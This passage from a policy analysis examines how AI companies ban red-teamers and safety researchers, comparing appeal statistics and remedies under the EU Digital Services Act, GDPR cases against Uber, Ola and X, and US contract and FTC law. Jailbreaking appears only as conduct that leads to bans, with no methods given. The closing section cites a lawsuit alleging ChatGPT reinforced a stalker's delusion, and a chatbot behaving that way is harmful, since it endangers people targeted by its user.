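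The 3.3% overturn rate is probably not the same as the error rate, because the people who appealed are unlikely to be a random sample of everyone banned, and reviewers are unlikely to be right every time. People who think they did nothing wrong probably appeal more often than spammers do, which would make the overturn rate higher than the error rate. Reviewers who wrongly reject appeals would lower the overturn rate. The table also counts only reversals on appeal, so it would presumably miss any accounts that Anthropic restored after noticing a fault itself, as OpenAI did in June.

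Anthropic could estimate how often its bans are mistaken by having people re-examine a random sample of them, including ones that nobody appealed. If they checked 1,000 bans and found 10 mistakes, the true rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%. The reviewers would have to be more accurate than the system they were checking, and they might need to ask the user in cases that depend on intent.

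### Why researchers don't show up in the totals

Even an exact error rate for all banned accounts would reveal little about safety researchers. Anthropic's total includes both accounts that broke its usage policy and accounts created from unsupported countries, and the company doesn't publish how many fall into each group. Bulk registrations can also inflate the total, since one person may control hundreds of accounts.

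If Anthropic had wrongly banned 1,000 safety researchers in the first half of 2026, and all of them had appealed and lost, they would have made up less than 0.01% of the banned accounts. Reinstating them all would have raised the overturn rate only from 10.6% to 10.8%. The table could therefore look almost the same whether the appeals process failed every researcher or none.

Anthropic also has to judge what a red-teamer intended, which is harder than checking whether someone signed up from an unsupported country. The error rate for bans on researchers could easily be many times the average. It could also be lower if Anthropic's staff look more closely at accounts that test safeguards, though nothing the company has published indicates that they do.

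Anthropic has some financial reason to avoid wrongful bans, but the incentive is weak for safety researchers. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic also warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. A large business customer can probably get an employee to look into a mistaken ban, but a researcher with one subscription brings in very little revenue.

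Anthropic could make its figures more useful by publishing bans, appeals and reversals separately for each rule, so that people banned for jailbreaks were not counted together with those banned for their location. It could also add a box to the appeal form for users who say they were doing safety research, and report how those appeals ended. Some attackers would tick the box, so the overturn rate for this group would still not show how often bans were mistaken. But if Anthropic rejected nearly all of these appeals, including those from people with dated protocols and published work, outsiders would have good reason to ask why.

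## What appeals and transparency rules on social media have shown

Banned social media users have long complained, as banned AI users do, about vague notices, quick rejections and having nobody outside the company to turn to. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires platforms to give reasons, offer a free appeal and cooperate with outside reviewers. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Whether it covers chatbots is a separate question, but its results show what happens when companies must follow such rules.

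### From the notice to an outside body

Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post or closes an account must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it and any use of automated tools. It must also cite the law or the clause in the terms that the user broke, explain why the conduct broke it, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. log4j, whom OpenAI banned for "cyber abuse", would have learned far more from such a notice. Platforms don't have to send one to spammers who post deceptive commercial material in bulk.

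Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the review, and the platform can't leave the decision entirely to automated systems.

Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to an outside body. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that a national regulator certifies each body, which must be independent of both platforms and users. Its members' pay can't depend on who wins. The user chooses the body and can still go to court.

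The outside body's decision doesn't bind the platform, although both sides must engage with the process in good faith. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) say the decisions are non-binding because experts and policymakers feared that binding ones would effectively privatize the courts.

### What the statements of reasons reveal

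Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public Transparency Database. According to the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*, it is the first of its kind. Each entry records the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground, the category of violation, whether the platform used automation, and some free text. Entries don't include the post itself, so outsiders can count a platform's decisions but not check whether they were right.

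*The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) analyzed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. It found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X had the most inconsistencies. It attributed some of the problem to the database itself, whose categories didn't always fit what the platforms needed to report.

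In *Automated Transparency* (2024), Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues examined 131 million statements from November 2023. They found some gains in transparency but concluded that the database leaves platforms a lot of discretion over how much to disclose. A platform can fill in the required fields without telling the user much. Both studies cover the database's first months, and platforms may have improved since.

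A platform's own rules also limit how specific its reasons can be. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms rather than responding to reports of illegal content, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A notice that only cites a vague clause, such as OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing", still leaves the user unsure what the clause means.

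### How often platforms reverse themselves

By February 2026, users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems since the law began to apply. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the figures in the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million appealed decisions for which they disclosed an outcome, or 39%. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but didn't report how they ended.

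Reversal rates vary widely around the averages. TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that users appealed, YouTube 10%, and the online shop SHEIN 94%. SHEIN's figure probably reflects disputes over product listings, which have little in common with bans. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate. But like Anthropic's overturn rate, it also depends on who appeals and how well the company reviews their cases.

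A right to appeal can also be hard to use. HateAid (2025), a German organization that supports victims of online abuse, tested how very large platforms handled reports and complaints between April 2024 and July 2025, and found serious deficiencies. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users explain themselves or submit evidence when they appealed. Under the same restrictions, a red-teamer appealing a loss of access to an AI model couldn't submit her testing protocol as evidence.

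More than a year later, on November 30, 2026, the Commission legally bound Meta, which owns both services, to its commitments. CEO Magazine Poland's *Meta to Simplify Facebook and Instagram Scam Reports Under EU DSA* (2026) reports that Meta has four months to simplify its appeals and its system for reporting illegal content.

The DSA also lets platforms temporarily stop processing complaints from users who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms reported 1.65 million suspensions for such complaints, and Maynard traced 1.52 million of them to YouTube. Some of these users were surely wasting reviewers' time, but YouTube itself judged which complaints were unfounded.

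### What the outside bodies decide

By September 2026, eleven certified bodies were taking disputes, but very few people used them. The largest platforms reported 14,989 outside disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided.

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and several other services. The main figures for the year to March 2026 come from its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) updates them to September, and EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) adds some of the totals behind the new percentages. The 88% in the table is calculated from the center's counts.

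| Disputes | Decisions | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| All outside bodies, Jul–Dec 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, Apr 2025–Mar 2026, all decisions | About 10,300 | 88% |
| The same year, only where it saw the content | About 2,900 | 59% |
| The same year, account suspensions where it saw the content | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, Oct 2025–Sep 2026, only where it saw the content | Nearly 5,000 | 74% |

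The gap between 88% and 59% comes from default decisions. The center asks the platform for the disputed content, and if the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the center may rule in the user's favor without judging the case. In the year to March 2026, defaults made up 72% of its decisions. The 85.5% for all outside bodies probably includes many defaults too, so it can't show that platforms were wrong that often.

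The newer 74% figure counts only cases where reviewers saw the content, but it is not proof that platforms got worse. The two reporting years overlap by six months, and the center began taking disputes about scams only in December 2025. It ruled against the platform in 86% of more than 1,000 cases about reported scams that had stayed online. Without those cases, the overall rate would still be roughly 71%, so scams explain only a small part of the rise.

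Many of these disputes are about posts that a platform left up, not penalties against the user. In the year to March 2026, the center disagreed with platforms in 63% of reviewed cases about posts left up and 52% of those about removed posts.

### Account bans are the hardest cases to review

Account suspensions are the closest match to a researcher's ban, and users fared worst in these appeals. By March 2026, people had asked Appeals Centre Europe to review more than 14,000 suspensions. Over 5,000 were within its scope, but it received the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases. It overturned about a third of the suspensions in those cases.

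The center asks platforms for the last piece of content that led to a ban. Platforms often said they couldn't find it. Some sent the user's profile biography instead, which was little help, and some wrongly claimed that bans for repeated violations fell outside Article 21. A ban can rest on a long history, so finding the evidence is harder than retrieving one deleted post, but without that evidence a company can't be confident that the ban was right.

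The process could work well when platforms sent the evidence. In 2025, a Romanian user lost a TikTok account for alleged hate speech. TikTok sent the post to the center, which found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok told the center that it had carried out the decision.

Google has shared much less. Between October 2025 and September 2026, Appeals Centre Europe asked it for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. YouTube had earlier said it couldn't share user data until the center had the necessary privacy safeguards, Black Belt News Network reported in October 2025. YouTube and the center have since signed a data-sharing agreement, so the lack of one no longer explains the shortfall.

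Even when a user wins a dispute, the platform often doesn't carry out the decision. The most detailed compliance data in Eder, Russo and colleagues' *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* come from User Rights, a certified body in Berlin. At TikTok, complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases, because TikTok either reversed itself early or followed a decision. The figure was 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta's platforms. Some of the people who wrote the article work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that its decisions deserve more respect. But Appeals Centre Europe had a similar experience. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in disputes brought by three civil-society groups, and knew of only a handful that they had carried out.

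The most useful part of the process may come before User Rights decides a case, when it sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites the platform to reconsider. Of its completed cases, 35.8% ended with the platform doing so. That share was more than half at one platform but only about 2% at another. A second look by the company may be enough to correct a mistaken ban.

Speed is also a problem. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days per case in the year to March 2026 and has since cut that by about two weeks. That is faster than most lawsuits, but a company could replace a new AI model during the 50 days a researcher spends waiting for a decision.

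### Fees and the quality of disputes

Sullivan and colleagues blame some of the system's weaknesses on a change to its fees. The DSA's system for outside disputes grew partly out of a laboratory experiment in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec turned content moderation into a game. Platforms in the game decided more accurately when users could take a dispute to an outside reviewer. The reviewer's decision was binding, and the user paid a substantial fee, which the platform refunded if the user won.

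The final law kept neither feature intact. Decisions aren't binding, and user fees are optional and small. Because users choose the body, each body has a reason to charge less than the others, and all eleven are now free for users. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system therefore encourages many disputes rather than good ones. They aren't neutral, because they run or advise a working group of online platforms, which pay for the disputes.

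Some evidence supports their worry. User Rights declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible, and fewer than half of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe received in the year to September 2026 were eligible. But an inadmissible case isn't necessarily frivolous, since users may not know what each body covers. For example, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September 2026, takes account suspensions only if the platform acted because of illegal content, so someone banned for breaking the platform's own rules has to go elsewhere.

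A fee also wouldn't make platforms send evidence or obey decisions. An external study for the Commission, published in November 2026, found problems with eligibility, information-sharing, telling users about the option, fees and implementation. It concluded that the system is working and developing but depends on clearer rules and good-faith cooperation, according to the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*. In December the Commission began a wider evaluation of the DSA that will cover both internal complaints and outside disputes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

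### Why an appeal may not feel fair

Even a good form of appeal may not make users trust the process. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment that tested this. Participants faced an unfavorable automated moderation decision and were given either one of several forms of appeal or none. The experiment measured whether they found the decision fair, accountable and trustworthy, and whether they felt in control.

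None of the appeals improved those perceptions compared with having no appeal. The experiment didn't measure whether appeals correct mistakes, so it doesn't show that they're useless. Participants' written responses suggest why they were dissatisfied. They objected to the decision, the use of automation, the system's inconsistency and the whole aim of moderating content. A reviewer who can only apply the existing rule can't address most of these objections. A researcher banned for a jailbreak would face the same problem, because her main complaint is probably that the rule has no exception for safety research.

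Meta set up its Oversight Board in 2020 and pays for it through a trust. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, and Meta must respond to these recommendations but may reject them.

The board chooses its cases and takes very few. In 2022 it received about 1.3 million appeals and published 12 decisions. At that rate it can't be a practical remedy for most users, although one decision can affect many people if Meta changes a rule. For its first five years, it also gave users no way to appeal an account ban. It reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021 because Meta referred the case, and it didn't announce its first case on a permanent ban until January 2026. A similar board for an AI company could help settle what "unsolicited safety testing" means, but a researcher halfway through a study would need another remedy.

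Funding can also raise doubts about independence. Appeals Centre Europe started with a one-time grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board. Its decisions against Meta's platforms give little reason to think it favors them, but companies that set up a reviewer for AI bans would need to address the same doubts.

### The Ad Observatory and the privacy defense

Social media companies have also shut out researchers who were studying them. The clearest case involved the Ad Observatory, a project run by Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues at New York University. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them, along with information about why they were shown those ads. The team used the data to look for ads missing from Facebook's public archive and to study how advertisers chose their audiences.

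Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election. On August 3, 2021, it disabled the researchers' personal accounts and their access to the ad archive's programming interface and CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts. Losing these tools also disrupted their work on misinformation.

Facebook said the extension collected data about people who hadn't agreed to it, and that it had acted to protect privacy in line with its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers, whose names appeared on ads that Facebook published. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about users' friends.

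Two days after the ban, Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement didn't stop Facebook from "creating exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest". Levine also complained that Facebook hadn't consulted the agency first. Facebook then acknowledged that the settlement hadn't forced it to ban the researchers, but still defended the ban as part of its privacy program.

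Levine's letter removed Facebook's best excuse but didn't order it to restore the accounts. Facebook also had a real reason to be cautious. The settlement followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app had collected data on millions of people who had never installed it. A company can reasonably inspect a research tool that collects other people's data, but an outside code review had addressed much of the concern before the ban.

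### AlgorithmWatch and Instagram

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organization in Berlin, used a similar method. About 1,500 volunteers installed its browser add-on, which recorded what appeared in their Instagram feeds. In 2020 the project reported that Instagram seemed more likely to show pictures of people in swimwear or underwear than other pictures from the same accounts. Facebook, which owned Instagram, disputed the method.

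In May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Instagram's terms and raised problems under European privacy law. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook warned that it would move to "more formal engagement" if the two sides couldn't resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a thinly veiled threat, ended the project in July and deleted the data. Facebook denied that it had threatened to sue.

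AlgorithmWatch ended its project without Facebook having to ban anyone. It was a small organization and didn't want to risk a legal fight with a company of that size. An appeals process couldn't have helped, because Facebook had made no decision that AlgorithmWatch could appeal. The two sides still disagree about what Facebook meant.

### A legal right to data, and the X decision

The DSA addresses part of this problem by giving researchers a right of access that doesn't depend on the platform's goodwill. Article 40 covers very large platforms and search engines. It lets qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofit organizations, study publicly accessible data if their work concerns the systemic risks described in the law. A national regulator can also approve a researcher to receive data that isn't public, under detailed rules that took effect on October 29, 2025.

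An approved researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, protect the data and publish her results free of charge. The platform can object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it then has to propose another way to meet the request. It can raise the same concerns that Facebook raised in 2021, but the regulator rules on them.

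On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty against any company under the DSA. The fine covered three breaches: the misleading design of X's blue verification mark, flaws in its advertising archive, and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping (copying it automatically from web pages). The Commission also found that X's application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. X had 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the archive and data access.

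X challenged the decision before the EU's General Court in February 2026. Even if the court upholds the fine, that won't give any particular researcher the data she requested, and the Commission took almost two years to decide the case after opening it. But the decision matters to anyone who tests AI systems because the Commission treated a clause in X's terms of service as part of the violation, so a law can limit what a company writes into its contract. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, so Article 40 may soon be relevant to OpenAI as well.

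### What changes when the account belongs to an AI tester

A duty to give specific reasons would carry over to AI accounts with little change. The company would name the clause, identify the conversation and disclose any use of automation. The rule that a person must supervise appeals would also carry over, and would make it harder to defend rejecting an appeal within minutes. An outside reviewer might be able to handle the workload. If Anthropic's users escalated appeals as rarely as social media users do, the company's 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 would have led to about 130 outside disputes. Banned users might escalate more often than people who lost a single post, but even ten times as many disputes would be far fewer than Appeals Centre Europe receives.

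An AI reviewer would have more trouble getting evidence. When a post is still online, Appeals Centre Europe can open the link itself if the platform doesn't respond. Nobody can do that with a private chatbot conversation, so an AI reviewer would be in the same weak position as the center is with account suspensions. Companies would have to promise to hand over the logs by a deadline. If they missed it, the reviewer could rely on the researcher's own transcripts instead of issuing an empty default decision. That would need some protection against altered transcripts, such as letting the company point out differences from its logs.

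Privacy should be less of an obstacle than it was for YouTube or the Ad Observatory, because a red-teamer's conversations are mostly her own and she can agree to share them. The exceptions would be tests that expose someone else's data, such as when a model reveals a private address. Some transcripts would also contain dangerous answers, so an outside body for AI disputes would need secure storage and reviewers with the right expertise. Most of the certified bodies weren't set up to provide these.

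A safety researcher can infer very little about her chances of winning an appeal from overturn rates on social media. Appeals Centre Europe mainly checks whether a platform applied its own policies correctly. Users often win by showing that their posts were allowed, as with satire that the center found automated systems had removed. A red-teamer may have deliberately produced what the usage policy forbids, so a reviewer who applied the policy correctly would uphold the ban. Independent review would help her only if the rules had an exception for good-faith research or the reviewer could set them aside.

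Even where Article 40 applies, it does not cover most red-teaming. It helps researchers see data that a service already holds, whereas a red-teamer has to create new conversations. The Ad Observatory's method has a closer equivalent, in which volunteers would donate their chats and researchers would look for bad advice or flattery in ordinary use. This would reveal common problems without anyone having to bypass safeguards, but it would probably miss a jailbreak that only a determined attacker would try. A researcher who wants to find that jailbreak before an attacker does still needs an account.

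## Taking a ban to a court, regulator or dispute body

A researcher whose internal appeal fails can ask a court, regulator or dispute body to overrule the company. In the European Union she can use the DSA, consumer law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data. An American mostly has to rely on a contract that the company wrote.

| Claim | What she must show | What she could get | Main weakness |
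|---|---|---|---|
| DSA duties (EU) | The service falls into the right legal category | Reasons, perhaps an outside review | The category is unsettled for chatbots |
| Access to data (GDPR Article 15) | The company holds data about her | The flags, scores and notes behind the ban | The company may redact them and fight for years |
| Automated decision (GDPR Article 22) | No real human involvement, and a significant effect on her | A human review | The reviewer can confirm the ban |
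| Unfair terms or breach of contract (EU) | The company broke the contract or relied on an unfair clause | A refund, perhaps restored access | She may have broken a valid rule |
| Breach of contract (US) | The company broke its own terms | A refund or small damages | The terms give the company wide discretion |
| Consumer protection (US) | The company misled her and she lost money | A refund | The company usually published the rule she broke |
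| Complaint to a regulator | A plausible breach of the law | An investigation | The regulator may not act on one person's case |

No reported ruling from 2025 or 2026 orders an AI company to restore a banned user's account. The most useful precedents come from cases against X and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

### Which part of the Digital Services Act covers a chatbot

The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law's duties depend on categories designed for older services. A hosting service stores information from users at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads this information to the public. A search engine lets users search, in principle, all websites.

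| If the chatbot is | The company owes a banned user |
|---|---|
| Any of the three | A contact point that isn't purely automated (Article 12) and proportionate enforcement of its terms (Article 14) |
| A hosting service | Also a statement of reasons (Article 17) |
| An online platform | Also a free internal appeal (Article 20) and access to an outside dispute body (Article 21) |
| A very large search engine | No extra right to appeal, but the company must assess risks to society and give researchers data (Articles 34 and 40) |

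A chatbot such as ChatGPT could reasonably count as a hosting service because it saves users' conversations and uploaded files so they can return to them. OpenAI could answer that it stores this material only to generate replies, and that much of it is the model's own text. But the duty to give reasons applies when a company restricts someone because of information they provided, and a red-teamer's prompts fit that description.

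ChatGPT is harder to classify as an online platform. Users can publish links to their conversations, but the DSA disregards public features that are minor and purely ancillary to another service. A jailbreak typed into a private chat isn't public. A banned red-teamer therefore probably can't insist on the outside review available to Instagram and TikTok users.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, calling it a "hybrid service" that qualifies because searching the web is one of the ways it can answer prompts, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

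The status of ChatGPT's ordinary chat function under the DSA is still unclear. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users are only part of its European audience, and that the chat function doesn't necessarily search the web. The designation decision doesn't appear to separate search from chat. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. Even so, they think there is a case that OpenAI must assess the chat function's risks as a "related system".

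The designation changes very little for a banned user, because the duties it adds protect the public as a whole. It also concerns ChatGPT, so it doesn't settle how the rules apply to Anthropic's Claude or to someone who tests OpenAI's models through the API.

Article 14 may be more useful to her because it also applies to search engines. It requires companies to enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research, so a researcher could argue that a permanent ban for a harmless test is disproportionate. That argument is plausible, but no court is known to have accepted it against an AI company.

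### What Uber and Ola had to tell their drivers

Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person request a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, and the company normally has a month to answer. She doesn't have to show that the company did anything wrong, so a request is usually a sensible first step after a ban. The data can include her prompts, the labels a classifier attached to them and an employee's notes on her account.

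Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects (Covington, *EU AI Act and GDPR*, 2025). A company may still automate a decision that is necessary for a contract, but it must let the person state her view, contest the decision and have a human look at it. Under Article 15, it must also give her meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

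Much of the Dutch case law comes from cases brought by drivers. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them a significant part of their income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that most of Uber's messages to them gave no details of the breach, and that Uber called its decisions final. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown that its employees played a meaningful part in these decisions, and ordered the company to explain the decisions.

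Uber couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to the explanation, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Six months later, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

The Court of Appeal ruled on Ola the same day. Its drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", as WageIndicator reports, and the court ordered Ola to explain how it used them in automated decisions. An AI company that scores accounts for signs of abuse might owe its users a similar explanation.

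In a December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on the result. By the same reasoning, an AI company would struggle to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever its classifier recommended. If OpenAI rejected a researcher's appeal within minutes, as some users say it did with theirs, that would help her argue that nobody had really considered her case.

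Under Article 22, judges can order a company to restore an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court gave Uber one week to reactivate a group of drivers and ordered it to pay €3,536.89, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But the ruling is a weak precedent because Uber didn't appear in court. A company can also ban the same person again once an employee has properly considered the case.

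A researcher may also find it harder than a driver to prove that a ban had a significant effect. Someone who loses the subject of her dissertation has a fair argument, and a stronger one than a hobbyist who can study another model.

### Danny Mekić against X

Danny Mekić's two cases against X are closer to a researcher's situation, because running his account wasn't his job. *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) describes him as an entrepreneur and PhD student who paid for X Premium. In October 2023 he posted about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse images. He learned from other users that X had hidden his account from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him, after an automated system flagged the post.

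Mekić sued without a lawyer through the European Small Claims Procedure, which handles cross-border claims worth up to €5,000. X objected that the case was too complicated and that meeting his demands would cost it far more than the limit. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled that the limit applies to the value of the claim to the claimant, not to how difficult the law is or how the ruling might affect other cases.

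The court found that X had broken its contract. X's terms let it stop paid services "at any time and for any reason", but the court held that this term was unfair under EU consumer law, so X couldn't rely on it. X had also failed to give the reasons that Article 17 requires. It had sent Mekić an automatic reply and then, three months later, a letter from its lawyer that still left out how he could challenge the restriction. The court didn't accept the size of X's platform as an excuse.

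Mekić won $1.87 for the service he had missed and €162.43 in costs. X also had to give him a working contact point within two weeks or pay €100 a day. But the court refused to declare that X had acted unlawfully, because Mekić had learned the reason for the restriction by then. A company can therefore withhold its reasons until someone sues, then supply them in time to avoid such a declaration. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) called the $1.87 the first award of damages under the DSA, though the court based it on the breach of contract.

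A banned red-teamer would face difficulties that Mekić didn't. X admitted that his post had broken no rule, but the red-teamer may have done exactly what the usage policy forbids, so she would have to show that the rule was unfair or that the company had enforced it disproportionately. Anthropic's and OpenAI's termination clauses are also narrower than X's, and OpenAI's European terms require it to act reasonably and objectively, so a judge might well uphold these clauses. Consumer law protects people who act outside their profession. Nobody disputed that Mekić was a consumer, but a company could argue that a salaried scientist, or anyone who signed the business contract for the API, is not.

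Mekić's other case concerned his data. In July 2024, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court ordered X to disclose the factors behind the automated decision, his "reputation scores" and his records in Guano, a system that tracks moderation of an account. X had to comply within a month or pay €4,000 a day. It released the Guano records with large parts blacked out as trade secrets, and it appealed.

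ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes how the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes itself and rejected most of X's objections. X had warned in general terms that users would evade its systems, but couldn't explain why showing this user the labels would cause that. The court let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because the times might help people who run bots.

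The appeal ruling came in April 2026, two and a half years after Mekić first asked for his data. He had received only about 10 percent of it, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

An AI company might have a better argument for secrecy when its classifier guards against something very dangerous. But under the Mekić ruling the company would have to explain the risk of disclosing each item it withheld.

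Researchers should request only what they need. *Privacy Newsletter May 2026* (2026) notes that the EU's Court of Justice has given companies some protection against abusive requests. A company might try to use that protection against someone who files requests mainly to apply pressure.

### Why American users usually lose

In the United States, the first obstacle is the contract's termination clause. Under California law, every contract includes an implied duty of good faith, so a researcher could argue that a company breached it by banning her to suppress her findings. But judges rarely let that duty override a power the contract clearly grants. The loss she can prove may also be only a month's subscription fee, too little to interest most lawyers.

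A banned researcher who sues OpenAI will probably have to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. This can be quicker than a lawsuit, but an arbitrator's decision doesn't set a precedent, so the next banned researcher would have to start again.

Users banned from social media have usually lost in court. The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from many claims about what they publish or remove. Judges have often compared a platform's choices to a newspaper's editorial judgments, according to Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026). In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a journalist whom Twitter had permanently banned sued for breach of contract and unfair competition. A California appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred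 her claims because they challenged Twitter's decision not to publish her posts.

These defenses fit chatbots less well. OpenAI doesn't publish a private conversation, so when it closes an account it isn't acting much like an editor. Section 230 also protects companies mainly as publishers of other people's words, while a chatbot's answers are arguably the company's own. A researcher might therefore get further than Murphy did, but she would still have to overcome the termination clause.

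A banned researcher could claim that the company misled her. OpenAI's usage policy permits "model evaluation", so someone who subscribed to evaluate a model and then lost her account for doing so might ask for a refund. OpenAI would point out that the same policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing". Some consumer laws cover only purchases for personal or household use, which could exclude a professional tester.

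The nearest current lawsuit is *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), though it doesn't involve a ban. Karl Kahn, a subscriber, accuses Anthropic of delivering far less usage than it advertised for its $100 and $200 monthly plans. He wants refunds for subscribers and permission to sue on behalf of a class, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*. His allegations are unproven, but if he wins, banned users would have a better argument that a company's advertising limits what it can do to paying customers.

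### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC enforces the federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and customers can't sue under it. In February 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into whether technology platforms had broken the law by denying or degrading users' access because of their speech or affiliations. The agency complained of confusing procedures that sometimes left people unable to appeal.

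The FTC received more than 3,000 comments. By the end of August 2026 it hadn't announced a lawsuit over banned accounts, but Insurance Journal reported that the agency was in the final stages of preparing a possible case against YouTube. The FTC was considering whether YouTube had deceived people by suspending them for content that its policies had led them to think was allowed. "Whatever your policies are, you have to follow them," the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that month.

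Such a case could easily fail. Some FTC career staff privately disagreed with filing it. *Fake News* (Lambert and Cooper, 2026) argues that the campaign is unjustified and likely to lose in court. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks an antitrust case over content moderation would also be hard to make.

Ferguson's principle would help a researcher whom a company invited to test its model and then banned. It would do little for most red-teamers, because a company that openly forbids jailbreaks doesn't deceive anyone by enforcing the rule. The inquiry also focuses on political opinions rather than jailbreaks. Even if the FTC won, it would be more likely to get YouTube to change its policies than to restore a particular person's account.

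### Complaints and lawsuits over AI accounts

At least one person who lost an AI account has complained to regulators. In *Open Letter to the European Data Protection Board*, Rada (2025) asked European authorities and the FTC to investigate Anthropic over a terminated Claude account. Rada accused the company of altering messages and profiling users, but the letter is the only evidence for these claims, and there is no known response. Legion LegalTech also sued over lost access to Claude, but it sued the US government, not Anthropic.

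In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked until a hearing in May, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. His ex-girlfriend had sued OpenAI within about the previous week because he had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she said that OpenAI had once deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, then restored it after employees reviewed it the next day.

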